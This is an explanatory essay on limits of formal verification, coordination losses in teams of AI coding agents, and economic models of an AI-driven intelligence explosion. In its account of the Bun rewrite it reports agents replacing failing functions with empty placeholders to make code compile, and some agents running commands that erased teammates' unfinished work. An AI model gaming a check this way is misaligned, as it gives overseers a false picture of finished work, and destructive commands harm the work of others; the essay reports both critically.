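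One bug in IronFleet's tools was potentially worse. If the program searching for a proof crashed, the build system didn't detect the crash and would have reported that any software, correct or not, had passed.

More recent software has the same weakness. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program verified in Lean, another language for proofs. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find one bug in behavior that nobody had specified, and another in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proof assumed was correct.

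For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. In a mailing-list thread titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Derek Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would be between verification and other ways of checking software, given the same resources. Nobody had made that comparison for these systems, and AI now changes it by reducing the work needed for testing as well as verification.

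If proofs took less work, engineers could verify more of the surrounding code. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and no shim bugs. Fonseca and colleagues suggest building verified communication libraries that many systems could share. Such libraries would have prevented nearly half of the shim bugs. But every proof eventually relies on a description of physical equipment. A proof based on the documents for Oxide's network chip would not have revealed that the chip needed two resets.

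### Errors in the specification

Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". Accidental difficulties, such as the labor of expressing a design in a programming language, come from the tools. Essential difficulties come from working out what the software should do and how its parts fit together. Brooks noted that even perfect verification shows only that a program meets its specification, and he thought the hardest part was arriving at a complete and consistent specification.

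In these terms, machine-checked proof removes errors between the specification and the code, and AI is making the labor of writing such proofs much less of an obstacle. Errors in the specification remain. (Finding an invariant doesn't fit neatly into either kind, since it requires understanding why a design works.)

The expiring lock has an error of this kind. Suppose a borrower checks its clock at 9.9 seconds, confirms that it still holds the lock, freezes for two seconds and then writes to a shared file. By then the server may have lent the lock to another machine. The two never held the lock at once, so the proven property is still true, but the late write can damage the file. Amazon's slow enactor failed in the same way when it acted on an outdated check.

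A better specification would restrict the writes, for example by requiring that no write from an earlier borrower reach the file after a later borrower has written to it. The server could then number the loans in order, and the file system could refuse any write with a lower loan number than one it had already accepted. Proving the original property would not have shown that this check was needed.

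AI can already help to test specifications. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the part of IronFleet that ignores repeated requests, by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification, so the specification had never required that part. They also built a tool that makes such changes at random. For three functions, it needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find an equivalent change. An AI that understood the program could probably choose its changes much better. It could also prove consequences of the specification and show people the surprising ones. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand for a simple counter, and found that the specification allowed one increase to take the counter to any value.

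The evidence that AI can write specifications is thinner. Strelbytska and colleagues had AI translate the same 16,459 pairs from TLA+, which produced 12,352 usable problems, more than twice as many as the conventional translator. The AI could supply assumptions that the original specifications didn't state, for instance because they were in a separate settings file. But its translations aren't guaranteed to be faithful, because the AI that checked them could share its misunderstandings. The AI also started from specifications that engineers had already written, which is easier than starting from a customer's description.

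*An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, describes using Claude to write the formal proofs for a research paper. People normally spend about ten times as long on such proofs as on the paper itself. With Claude writing the proofs, they spent only one to two times as long. Specification became the bottleneck, as most of that time went into the statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds.

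In a Hacker News discussion of Kleppmann's post (evakhoury, 2025), a commenter argued that writing specifications would be a serious obstacle, because people don't know exactly what they want and few can read a formal specification. Kleppmann had anticipated part of this objection. He thinks that writing a specification is vastly easier than writing a proof, and that AI could translate between formal and ordinary language. Some details might be lost in translation, but he considers that risk manageable.

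Translation helps only once people agree on what they want. When Fonseca and colleagues reported that IronFleet's specification allowed a repeated request to take effect twice, the developers replied that they knew this and did not consider it a bug. The two groups of experts understood the same technical term differently. An AI could have pointed out the ambiguity in minutes, but someone would still have had to decide whether the specification should forbid the repetition.

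## Teams of AI agents working on one project

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now called Brooks's law. The newcomers have to learn the project from people who are already busy, someone has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

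The number of possible conversations grows much faster than the number of workers. Among n workers there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs, which is 45 for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand. If every pair needs five minutes a week, each of the ten workers spends 45 minutes a week in conversation, while each of the thousand would spend 83 hours. Thinking faster does not help much with this. AI agents that talk a hundred times as fast as people also do the rest of their work a hundred times as fast, so conversation takes up the same share of their time.

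### What a hierarchy saves and loses

Few projects need every pair of workers to communicate. If each supervisor directs ten others, a thousand workers need 100 managers, ten directors and one head. This structure has 1,110 reporting lines, and nobody deals directly with more than 11 others.

A hierarchy of managers loses information. If each of a thousand workers writes one page a week and every manager condenses ten pages into one, the head reads ten pages instead of a thousand. When a worker discovers a fact that someone in a distant department needs, it has to pass through five managers. If each of them passes it on 90 percent of the time, it arrives 59 percent of the time.

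More capable managers could improve this. If each manager could direct 32 people, a thousand workers would need only two levels of management. The fact would then pass through three managers and arrive 73 percent of the time. AI managers that read quickly and remember everything could therefore reduce the number of management levels, if they can understand what they read.

### Dividing the work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether Amdahl's law applies to AI teams. They gave one to five identical agents three coding projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, and a program that draws an image. Each project had 20 small tasks and came in three versions. In the most parallel version, 18 tasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16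 depended on one another. They treated 90, 50 and 20 percent of the work in these versions as parallel, so Amdahl's law predicted that five agents would be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the tasks in advance. As expected, teams sped up parallel projects the most and barely sped up serial ones. Even on parallel projects, teams typically worked only 2.2 times as fast as one agent, significantly below Amdahl's limit. The shortfall came mainly from teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the limit. On serial projects, teams processed 5.8 times as much text as one agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

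In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks and discussed who should do what. The median speedup across all projects fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced teammates' finished work, and began tasks before the work those tasks depended on was ready. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams exchanged more messages, and some agents spent whole rounds talking without completing anything. One benefit was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones, and the average wait for the slowest agent in a round fell from 2.6 to 1.4 seconds.

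Coordination takes more effort than the first experiment suggests. The researchers already knew which tasks depended on which, so dividing the work took the team no effort. On a real project, someone has to discover these dependencies, and often they become clear only after work has begun.

Teams can help agents get more answers right, as well as get answers sooner. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five structures on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The structures were a single agent; agents working separately, with their answers joined together unchecked; agents working under a lead agent that assigned and checked their work; agents debating one another; and agents that had a lead agent but also talked directly to one another. The table gives average success rates for three kinds of work.

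| Work | One agent | Separate agents | Lead agent | Debate | Lead agent and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

The financial questions split easily into separate parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings and a third examines the effect on operations. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft the object, in that order. Teams assigned these steps to different agents, including one that checked an inventory everyone could already see, and used up their budget explaining the steps to each other.

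Kim and colleagues gave a team about the same total budget as a single agent, so each member could do less. This is the right comparison for someone deciding how to use a fixed budget. It is less informative about a company that can give every agent a full budget, which is the case that matters for forecasts of very fast progress.

Under these budgets, teams brought little benefit once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Separate agents amplified errors an estimated 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for agents under a lead agent. These estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, measure the extra work that errors caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

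Kim and colleagues varied team size, up to nine agents, on only two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. Their formula for larger teams predicts about 157 exchanges for a team of ten, compared with seven for one agent, but it is not reliable for a team of a thousand.

### When each agent knows only a part

Another problem with larger teams is that each member sees a smaller share of the information. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data equally among 2 to 100 agents and asked every agent a question about the full dataset. The questions had three levels of difficulty. On the easiest level, which includes finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. On the middle level, which includes computing a running total, each agent mainly needs information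 from its neighbors. On the hardest level, which includes sorting all the numbers, any agent may need data from any other.

For comparison, a single agent received all the data. The data grew with the size of the team, so the single agent's task became harder too. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with the single agent first and the team second.

| Team size | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
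|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% → 82% | 90% → 62% | 80% → 41% |
| 10 | 77% → 51% | 73% → 22% | 60% → 9% |
| 50 | 33% → 18% | 30% → 6% | 27% → 0% |
| 100 | 20% → 10% | 13% → 5% | 10% → 0% |

Even with two agents, the success rate was 15 to 49 percent lower than a single agent's. With fifty agents, it was 46 percent lower on the easiest level, 80 percent lower on the middle level and zero on the hardest.

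The agents usually found a sensible way to communicate. When they had to find the largest number, for example, one agent collected the others' numbers without being assigned to do so. They had more trouble reaching a correct answer together. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs. In 37 percent, some agents answered before they had gathered enough information; in 30 percent, agents settled on different answers; and in 29 percent, agents had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had several of these problems. In one run with 100 agents, 86 agreed on an answer while the others submitted 11 different ones. On the hardest level, self-appointed leaders made results worse because they could not process all the data they received. A flatter hierarchy would have the same weakness if its managers took on more than they could handle.

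These tasks are harder on teams than most real projects in two ways. First, all the data fitted into one agent's working memory, so dividing it had no advantage. Real teams often divide information because no single member could hold it all. Second, every agent had to report the complete answer, while someone building part of a large program seldom needs to know how the rest works, as long as the parts fit together.

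Comparing a team with a single agent can also confuse the effects of coordination with those of information. A team that makes more searches or reads more documents than the single agent may win for that reason alone. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) make this point in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They compared five structures on 100 prediction-market questions, using the same model, tools and instructions for each. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between two structures was statistically significant, though with only 100 questions, only large differences were likely to show up.

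### Large projects that worked

Some much larger teams have nevertheless finished substantial projects. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust catches many common memory errors before a program runs. The original had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with as many as 64 agents working at once. At list prices the work would have cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, so the company would never have attempted it by hand.

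Few of the 2,016 possible pairs among the 64 agents needed to communicate. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. A workflow then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded this in a table. Each translating agent needed only the guide, the table and the Zig file it was translating. After one agent had translated a file, two others searched the translation for mistakes and another applied their corrections.

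The first attempt at full scale failed within minutes. The agents shared one copy of the project, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands. Because giving each agent its own copy would have filled the disk, he divided the agents among four copies, with 16 on each. Later, when he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He changed the instructions so that the reviewing agents would reject such workarounds.

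The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first draft took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the 11-day rewrite therefore went to making the program work and pass its tests on six kinds of machine. Adding more agents to translate code would have done little to shorten that stage. At times all the agents had to wait for one disk, because a single slow search could block it for minutes.

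Bun was unusually easy to divide. The Zig program already specified what each file had to do. Bun's tests, which make about a million checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version unchanged. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner has an interest in the project's success because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025. However, he also lists 19 faults that the translation introduced.

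In February 2026, Anthropic described a smaller team. The company's researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in about two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it relied on existing tools for some steps and produced slow programs.

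At first the agents could work on different failed tests. But building Linux was one large task, so all 16 ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's solutions. They were no faster than one agent until Carlini found a way to divide the problem using GCC, an established compiler. He had GCC compile most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve a file the new compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different faults.

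In January 2026, Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, reported that hundreds of agents had written over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. In an earlier attempt, agents with equal roles had claimed tasks from a shared list. They held locks on the list for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out without coordinating with each other.

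Cursor's browser project could be divided among agents because browsers have published standards and many features that can be built separately. The agents produced a million lines of code, which shows that many agents can write at once but not that their work fits together. Outside programmers reported that the first published version did not compile, so the result is weaker evidence than Bun.

In all three projects, agents could find out what was correct by consulting an older program, a set of tests, another compiler or a published standard instead of asking each other. These references replaced most of the conversations that Brooks worried about. A new kind of product has no older version to compare with, and someone has to decide what it should do before anyone can write such tests.

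### The automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the broadest case that AI will remove coordination costs in his 2025 essay "What fully automated firms will look like". He argues that people overlook the advantages AI workers would have from being digital, which depend little on each worker's intelligence. A firm with one excellent AI engineer could copy it thousands of times, including skills nobody has written down. The firm could also combine what the copies learn, so that a chief executive might know in detail what was happening in every department. Copies might exchange their internal representations directly instead of translating them into words.

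Patel connects this to the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms grow until organizing more work internally costs more than buying it from others. If coordination inside a firm became much cheaper, firms could become much larger. He doesn't conclude that one firm would absorb the whole economy, because even an excellent internal planner needs an outside test of its plans, such as profit and loss.

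This argument affects Brooks's three reasons differently. Training newcomers takes much less work with AI agents. Bun's agents still had to learn the project's rules, but Sumner and Claude wrote them once, and any number of agents could then read them in moments. A human team has to repeat much of this training for each new member.

Better AI should become faster at redividing the work, since that is a mental task. But some work cannot be divided well because its steps depend on one another.

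Keeping everyone informed is the hardest of Brooks's problems to solve. Copies of a model start with the same training, but each then reads different files and sees different errors, so they still have to tell each other what they find. If one agent finds out why a test fails and finishes without recording the reason, the next agent may have to work it out again.

The agents in these projects shared knowledge through files and messages, rather than combining what they learned in the way Patel imagines. Kim and colleagues point out that this forces agents to compress what they know. They mention the direct exchange of internal representations as a possible remedy, but did not test it. Such an exchange could let copies pass on much more, but the receiving agent would still have to work out which of a thousand other agents' discoveries mattered for its own task. The Silo-Bench agents often failed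 even when they had received all the information they needed.

Copies of an AI may also work together less smoothly than Patel's argument suggests. Sumner treats an agent that has written some code as biased toward getting it accepted, much like a human programmer, so he had other agents criticize it. Some agents followed the instruction to make the code compile by replacing functions with placeholders, which defeated the purpose of the instruction, a problem familiar to managers of human workers.

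### Mistakes that copies share

Copying a good engineer also copies the engineer's blind spots. The effect on a group's judgment can be large. Suppose n agents each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth just under five. No number of further agents would bring the total above five.

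Models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, compared several hundred models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

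AI copies make the same mistakes partly because some problems are difficult. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students or teams of students write the same program independently. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. A fair comparison between AI copies and people should therefore account for the fact that people also make some of the same mistakes as each other.

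Discussion between agents can correct mistakes or spread them. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematical problem whose correct answer is 13. After the agents read each other's reasoning, one of the two that answered 17 finds its mistake, and the majority changes to 13. A team of language models that stops at its first majority may therefore stop too early, unlike a database, which can rely on a value once it has settled on it by majority vote.

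Waiting until every agent has answered is slow. When Ruan and colleagues tested three models on competition mathematics, the slowest took 371 seconds per round on average and the fastest took 6. They designed a system that instead stops once enough agents have held to the same answer for long enough. It was between 1.2 and 20 times as fast as existing methods, with accuracy within 2.5 percent of theirs.

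An AI agent can keep its answer after seeing other agents' answers and still be wrong. On a test of general knowledge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 62 percent of the time before seeing the others' answers. It then changed only one answer in 100, so it kept nearly all of its mistakes. The weaker Llama 3.1-8B changed 64 in 100, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 79 percent.

Using different models is an obvious remedy, but it helps only if they are all good enough to contribute, and the results so far are modest. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-search test. Under a lead agent, mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, and most of that gain seemed to come from the strongest member.

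Agents can also have different information and instructions. In the Bun project, reviewing agents saw only the proposed changes, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious errors that the compiler missed, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

Two reviewers examined every line that the agents committed, but 19 faults got through. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a check written in Zig always runs, while a similar-looking check in Rust is left out of the finished program. One of these checks also performed a necessary update, so the update was lost too. The author and the reviewers were copies of Claude, and the resemblance may have misled them all, though human reviewers might have missed the faults as well. Running the finished program revealed the difference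 between the Zig and Rust code.

### Whether newer models lose less

If coordination losses come mainly from weak models, they should shrink as models improve. In the clearest comparison on a single test, by Mieczkowski and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to Amdahl's limit on parallel projects, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The three models came out within a few months of each other, so this shows a difference between models rather than a trend over time. Teams of every model, including Claude, did worse when they had to organize themselves than when they were assigned tasks.

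Silo-Bench shows larger differences between models. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 61 percent of the time in teams of two and 18 percent in teams of 100. It therefore kept about 30 percent of its initial success rate, compared with 19 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B. This may be partly because DeepSeek-V3.1 coordinates better, but larger teams also had tasks with more data, which a better model would handle more successfully even alone. On the hardest level, DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate also fell to zero with 50 agents. Liu and colleagues tested no closed models, and much stronger models have appeared since.

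Better models can also make teams less useful. In tests by Kim and colleagues, stronger models did better in every structure, but a team added less when one agent could already do most of the work. A company might then use fewer agents on each task and more agents on separate tasks.

The large projects show a clearer change over time, but they do not isolate the effect of coordination. According to Carlini, earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could pass large sets of tests but could not compile large real programs. Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler that built Linux. Bun's agents mostly used a later model, Claude Fable 5, before its release. Better models made larger projects possible, but each project also had a person who noticed when agents were obstructing one another and changed how they worked. None of the experiments measured how well an AI would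 do that job on a large project. The AI would have to recognize that 16 busy agents were all solving the same problem and find another way to divide the work.

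## Automated research: how many researchers can work at once

The largest coding projects so far have used dozens or hundreds of AI agents, but a leading AI company could run far more. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses around 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. If models became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ.

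A workforce of that size might cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI greatly accelerates AI progress by doing the research itself. Whether this happens depends on how quickly discoveries get harder and how many researchers can do useful work at the same time.

### The standard model

Economists usually describe progress in a technology with the equation

g = δR^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, g is the rate at which A grows, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the growth rate a team of fixed size can achieve falls by 24 percent each time A doubles.

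With human researchers, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, R grows with A. Suppose A measures how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so R is proportional to A, and

g = cA^(λ − β)

where c is another constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement adds more than enough research effort to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one, and progress accelerates even without new chips. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is therefore above 1 when automated research would speed itself up and below 1 when it would slow down.

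Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates. Each doubling of A then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Taken literally, the example implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that models of this kind break down in the limit, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

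A λ of 1.40 is itself hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which leaves no room for duplicated work. The value of λ matters because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take about 3.7 years instead of 1.5.

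### Estimates from history

Researchers can estimate r from a period when research effort and technology both grew steadily. For g to stay constant, R^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI's efficiency at a fixed task rises about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. In logarithmic terms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

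*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most widely cited estimates. Its central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The value is 1.89 for language models (90 percent interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The interval for the third field is 0.38 to 2.71. Only the language-model interval excludes values below 1. An earlier study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues had a central estimate of 0.83.

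These numbers have several weaknesses, most of which Chan and colleagues describe. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field. This count omits researchers in neighboring fields whose ideas the field borrowed, so the estimate of r is wrong if those fields grew at a different rate. They also measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them.

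Computing power is a more serious problem because it grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress that the estimates attribute to better software may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed supply of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical estimates. Other omissions push the estimates down. Most studies leave out improvements made after the main training run, and counting researchers ignores the possibility that better AI might have ideas that no number of weaker researchers would have.

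### Trammell's objection

The standard model also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. The economist Phil Trammell considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A company that doubles everything that goes into a factory can at least make twice as many goods by repeating what it already does. But if it doubles everything that goes into research, the second team might produce the same blueprint as the first, and a second copy of a blueprint is nearly worthless.

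He gives the example of a factory that wants to build robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but somebody has to build it first.

Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean the tools that let people or AIs divide up research, work on the parts at the same time and combine the results. Useful research effort then equals the effort available or the effort that current tools can absorb, whichever is smaller. He thinks these tools have usually improved fast enough that the main obstacle has been a shortage of researchers. The tools could become the main obstacle if AI multiplied the number of researchers within a few years.

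One reason for the ceiling is the serial depth of experiments, meaning the number of steps that must happen one after another. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one requires something else, such as faster chips. Researchers can't avoid this limit by testing every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store in the observable universe. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2026) argues that some problems, including physical simulations and some mathematical reasoning, inherently require long sequences of dependent steps. Better tools for dividing work would not help much with such problems.

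The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate. Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas to test, and each researcher picks one at random. A thousand researchers would test only about 632 different ideas, because many would pick the same ones. With perfect coordination they would test all 1,000, and any extra researchers would have nothing to add until the results led to better ideas. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper about how to recognize when a crash program could build human-level AI, similarly concludes that spending more money speeds up a project most when there are many separate approaches to try and tests give quick results.

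Like Patel, Trammell expects AI researchers to coordinate much better than people. This could greatly increase the number that can work together, but perhaps only once. Further increases would then require research into coordination, which has its own limit. The losses measured in teams of AI agents suggest that even small teams of current systems are still far from coordinating perfectly.

His argument concerns only the benefit of having more researchers. Automation could also speed up research by making each researcher better at choosing what to work on. AI researchers would presumably not leave to start competing companies. They currently think too much alike, but developers might eventually make their thinking more varied than a human team's. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

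### How much the ceiling matters

Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but still faster than "the technological frontier", an explosion occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

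An example that is not from Trammell's work shows the difference. Let λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so r = 1.5, and let the available research effort equal A. Suppose parallelization technology limits useful effort to A^s. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.6s − 0.4).

| Useful research effort | Growth rate varies as | Growth rate after A rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| A (no binding limit) | A^0.2 | 4.0 times as high |
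| A^0.8 | A^0.08 | 1.7 times as high |
| A^(2/3) | constant | unchanged |
| A^0.5 | A^(−0.1) | half as high |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases if "the technological frontier" means the effort needed to keep growth steady, which is A^(2/3) here. In the last row, progress slows even though r is still 1.5. Historical estimates of r therefore can't settle the question, although an r below 1 would rule out an explosion on fixed chips in Trammell's model too.

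The ceiling's starting level matters as much as its growth. Suppose that when AI takes over research, the available tools could already absorb 100 times as much effort as there is. If the ceiling then rises as A^0.5, research effort does not reach it until AI is 10,000 times as efficient. If it rises as A^0.8, effort does not reach it until AI is ten billion times as efficient, an improvement of ten factors of ten. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after automation before it approaches its limits. AI efficiency might therefore stop improving for other reasons before parallelization technology became the bottleneck, in which case Trammell's ceiling could exist but make little difference to an intelligence explosion.

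### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If AI greatly increases the amount of thinking while the number of chips stays the same, experiments could become the bottleneck.

How severe this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, both inputs are essential, and unlimited thinking can raise progress only to a ceiling. With equal weights on thinking and computing power, and no duplicated effort, the ceiling is

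2^(σ / (1 − σ))

times the original pace. This is about 3 when σ is 0.61, 32 when it is 0.83, and half a million when it is 0.95. Tom Davidson discusses the middle value in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an essay that responds to economists' arguments about this bottleneck. He observes that with such a formula, an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Even so, that would compress a year of progress into 12 days.

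The need for experiments could prevent an explosion even without a fixed ceiling. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of research input and thinking for one-third, and σ is exactly 1, an eightfold increase in AI researchers on the same chips would only double total research input. This would divide r by three, reducing even Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6. According to a forum summary of their post, they also found in data from AI companies that accounting for computing power cut the returns about threefold, to below 1.

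In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate σ for AI research. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution between inputs to easy substitution. The result seems to depend on what counts as a useful experiment. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

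Suppose a useful test always takes 1 percent as much computing power as the largest training run. If that run uses all of a company's chips for three months, the same chips could run only 100 tests in that time. Better algorithms make both the tests and the main run more efficient, but the company will use the gain to train a better model that again needs all the chips, so it can still run only 100 tests.

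The ceiling would rise if small experiments could replace large ones. Chan, Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones, and that more research might improve these predictions. AI might also find approaches that need less computing power, or improvements that need no experiments. But a company that tested the transformer only on small models could have underestimated it. It is unknown whether AI could learn to predict which ideas will work better at larger scale, but researchers could study this now by asking models to forecast the results of large experiments from small ones.

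### Research tasks that AI cannot yet do

The standard calculation of r assumes AI has already taken over all research. But AI will probably take over some tasks before others, and the tasks humans still do could slow the research as a whole.

Tadepalli's model addresses this problem. He rejects the standard model's assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, research consists of many essential tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and people must do the rest. AI progress raises both α, which he calls capability, and the amount of work a chip can do on automated tasks, which he calls efficiency.

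Even if AI did its share infinitely fast, the fixed human staff would limit total research to

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what they could do alone, where σ now describes how easily one research task makes up for another. With his central value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI does half the tasks and about 370 when it does 90 percent. As in Jones's calculation, part of the gain comes from moving resources to the tasks that remain.

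For progress to keep accelerating, both this limit and the amount of AI labor have to rise fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research is eventually held up waiting for people, and if only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labor is spread over more tasks. Each condition has its own version of r, and Tadepalli shows that both must be above 1.

The efficiency return is the 1.07 given above. For the capability return, Tadepalli uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that AI can complete in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. These figures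 give a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

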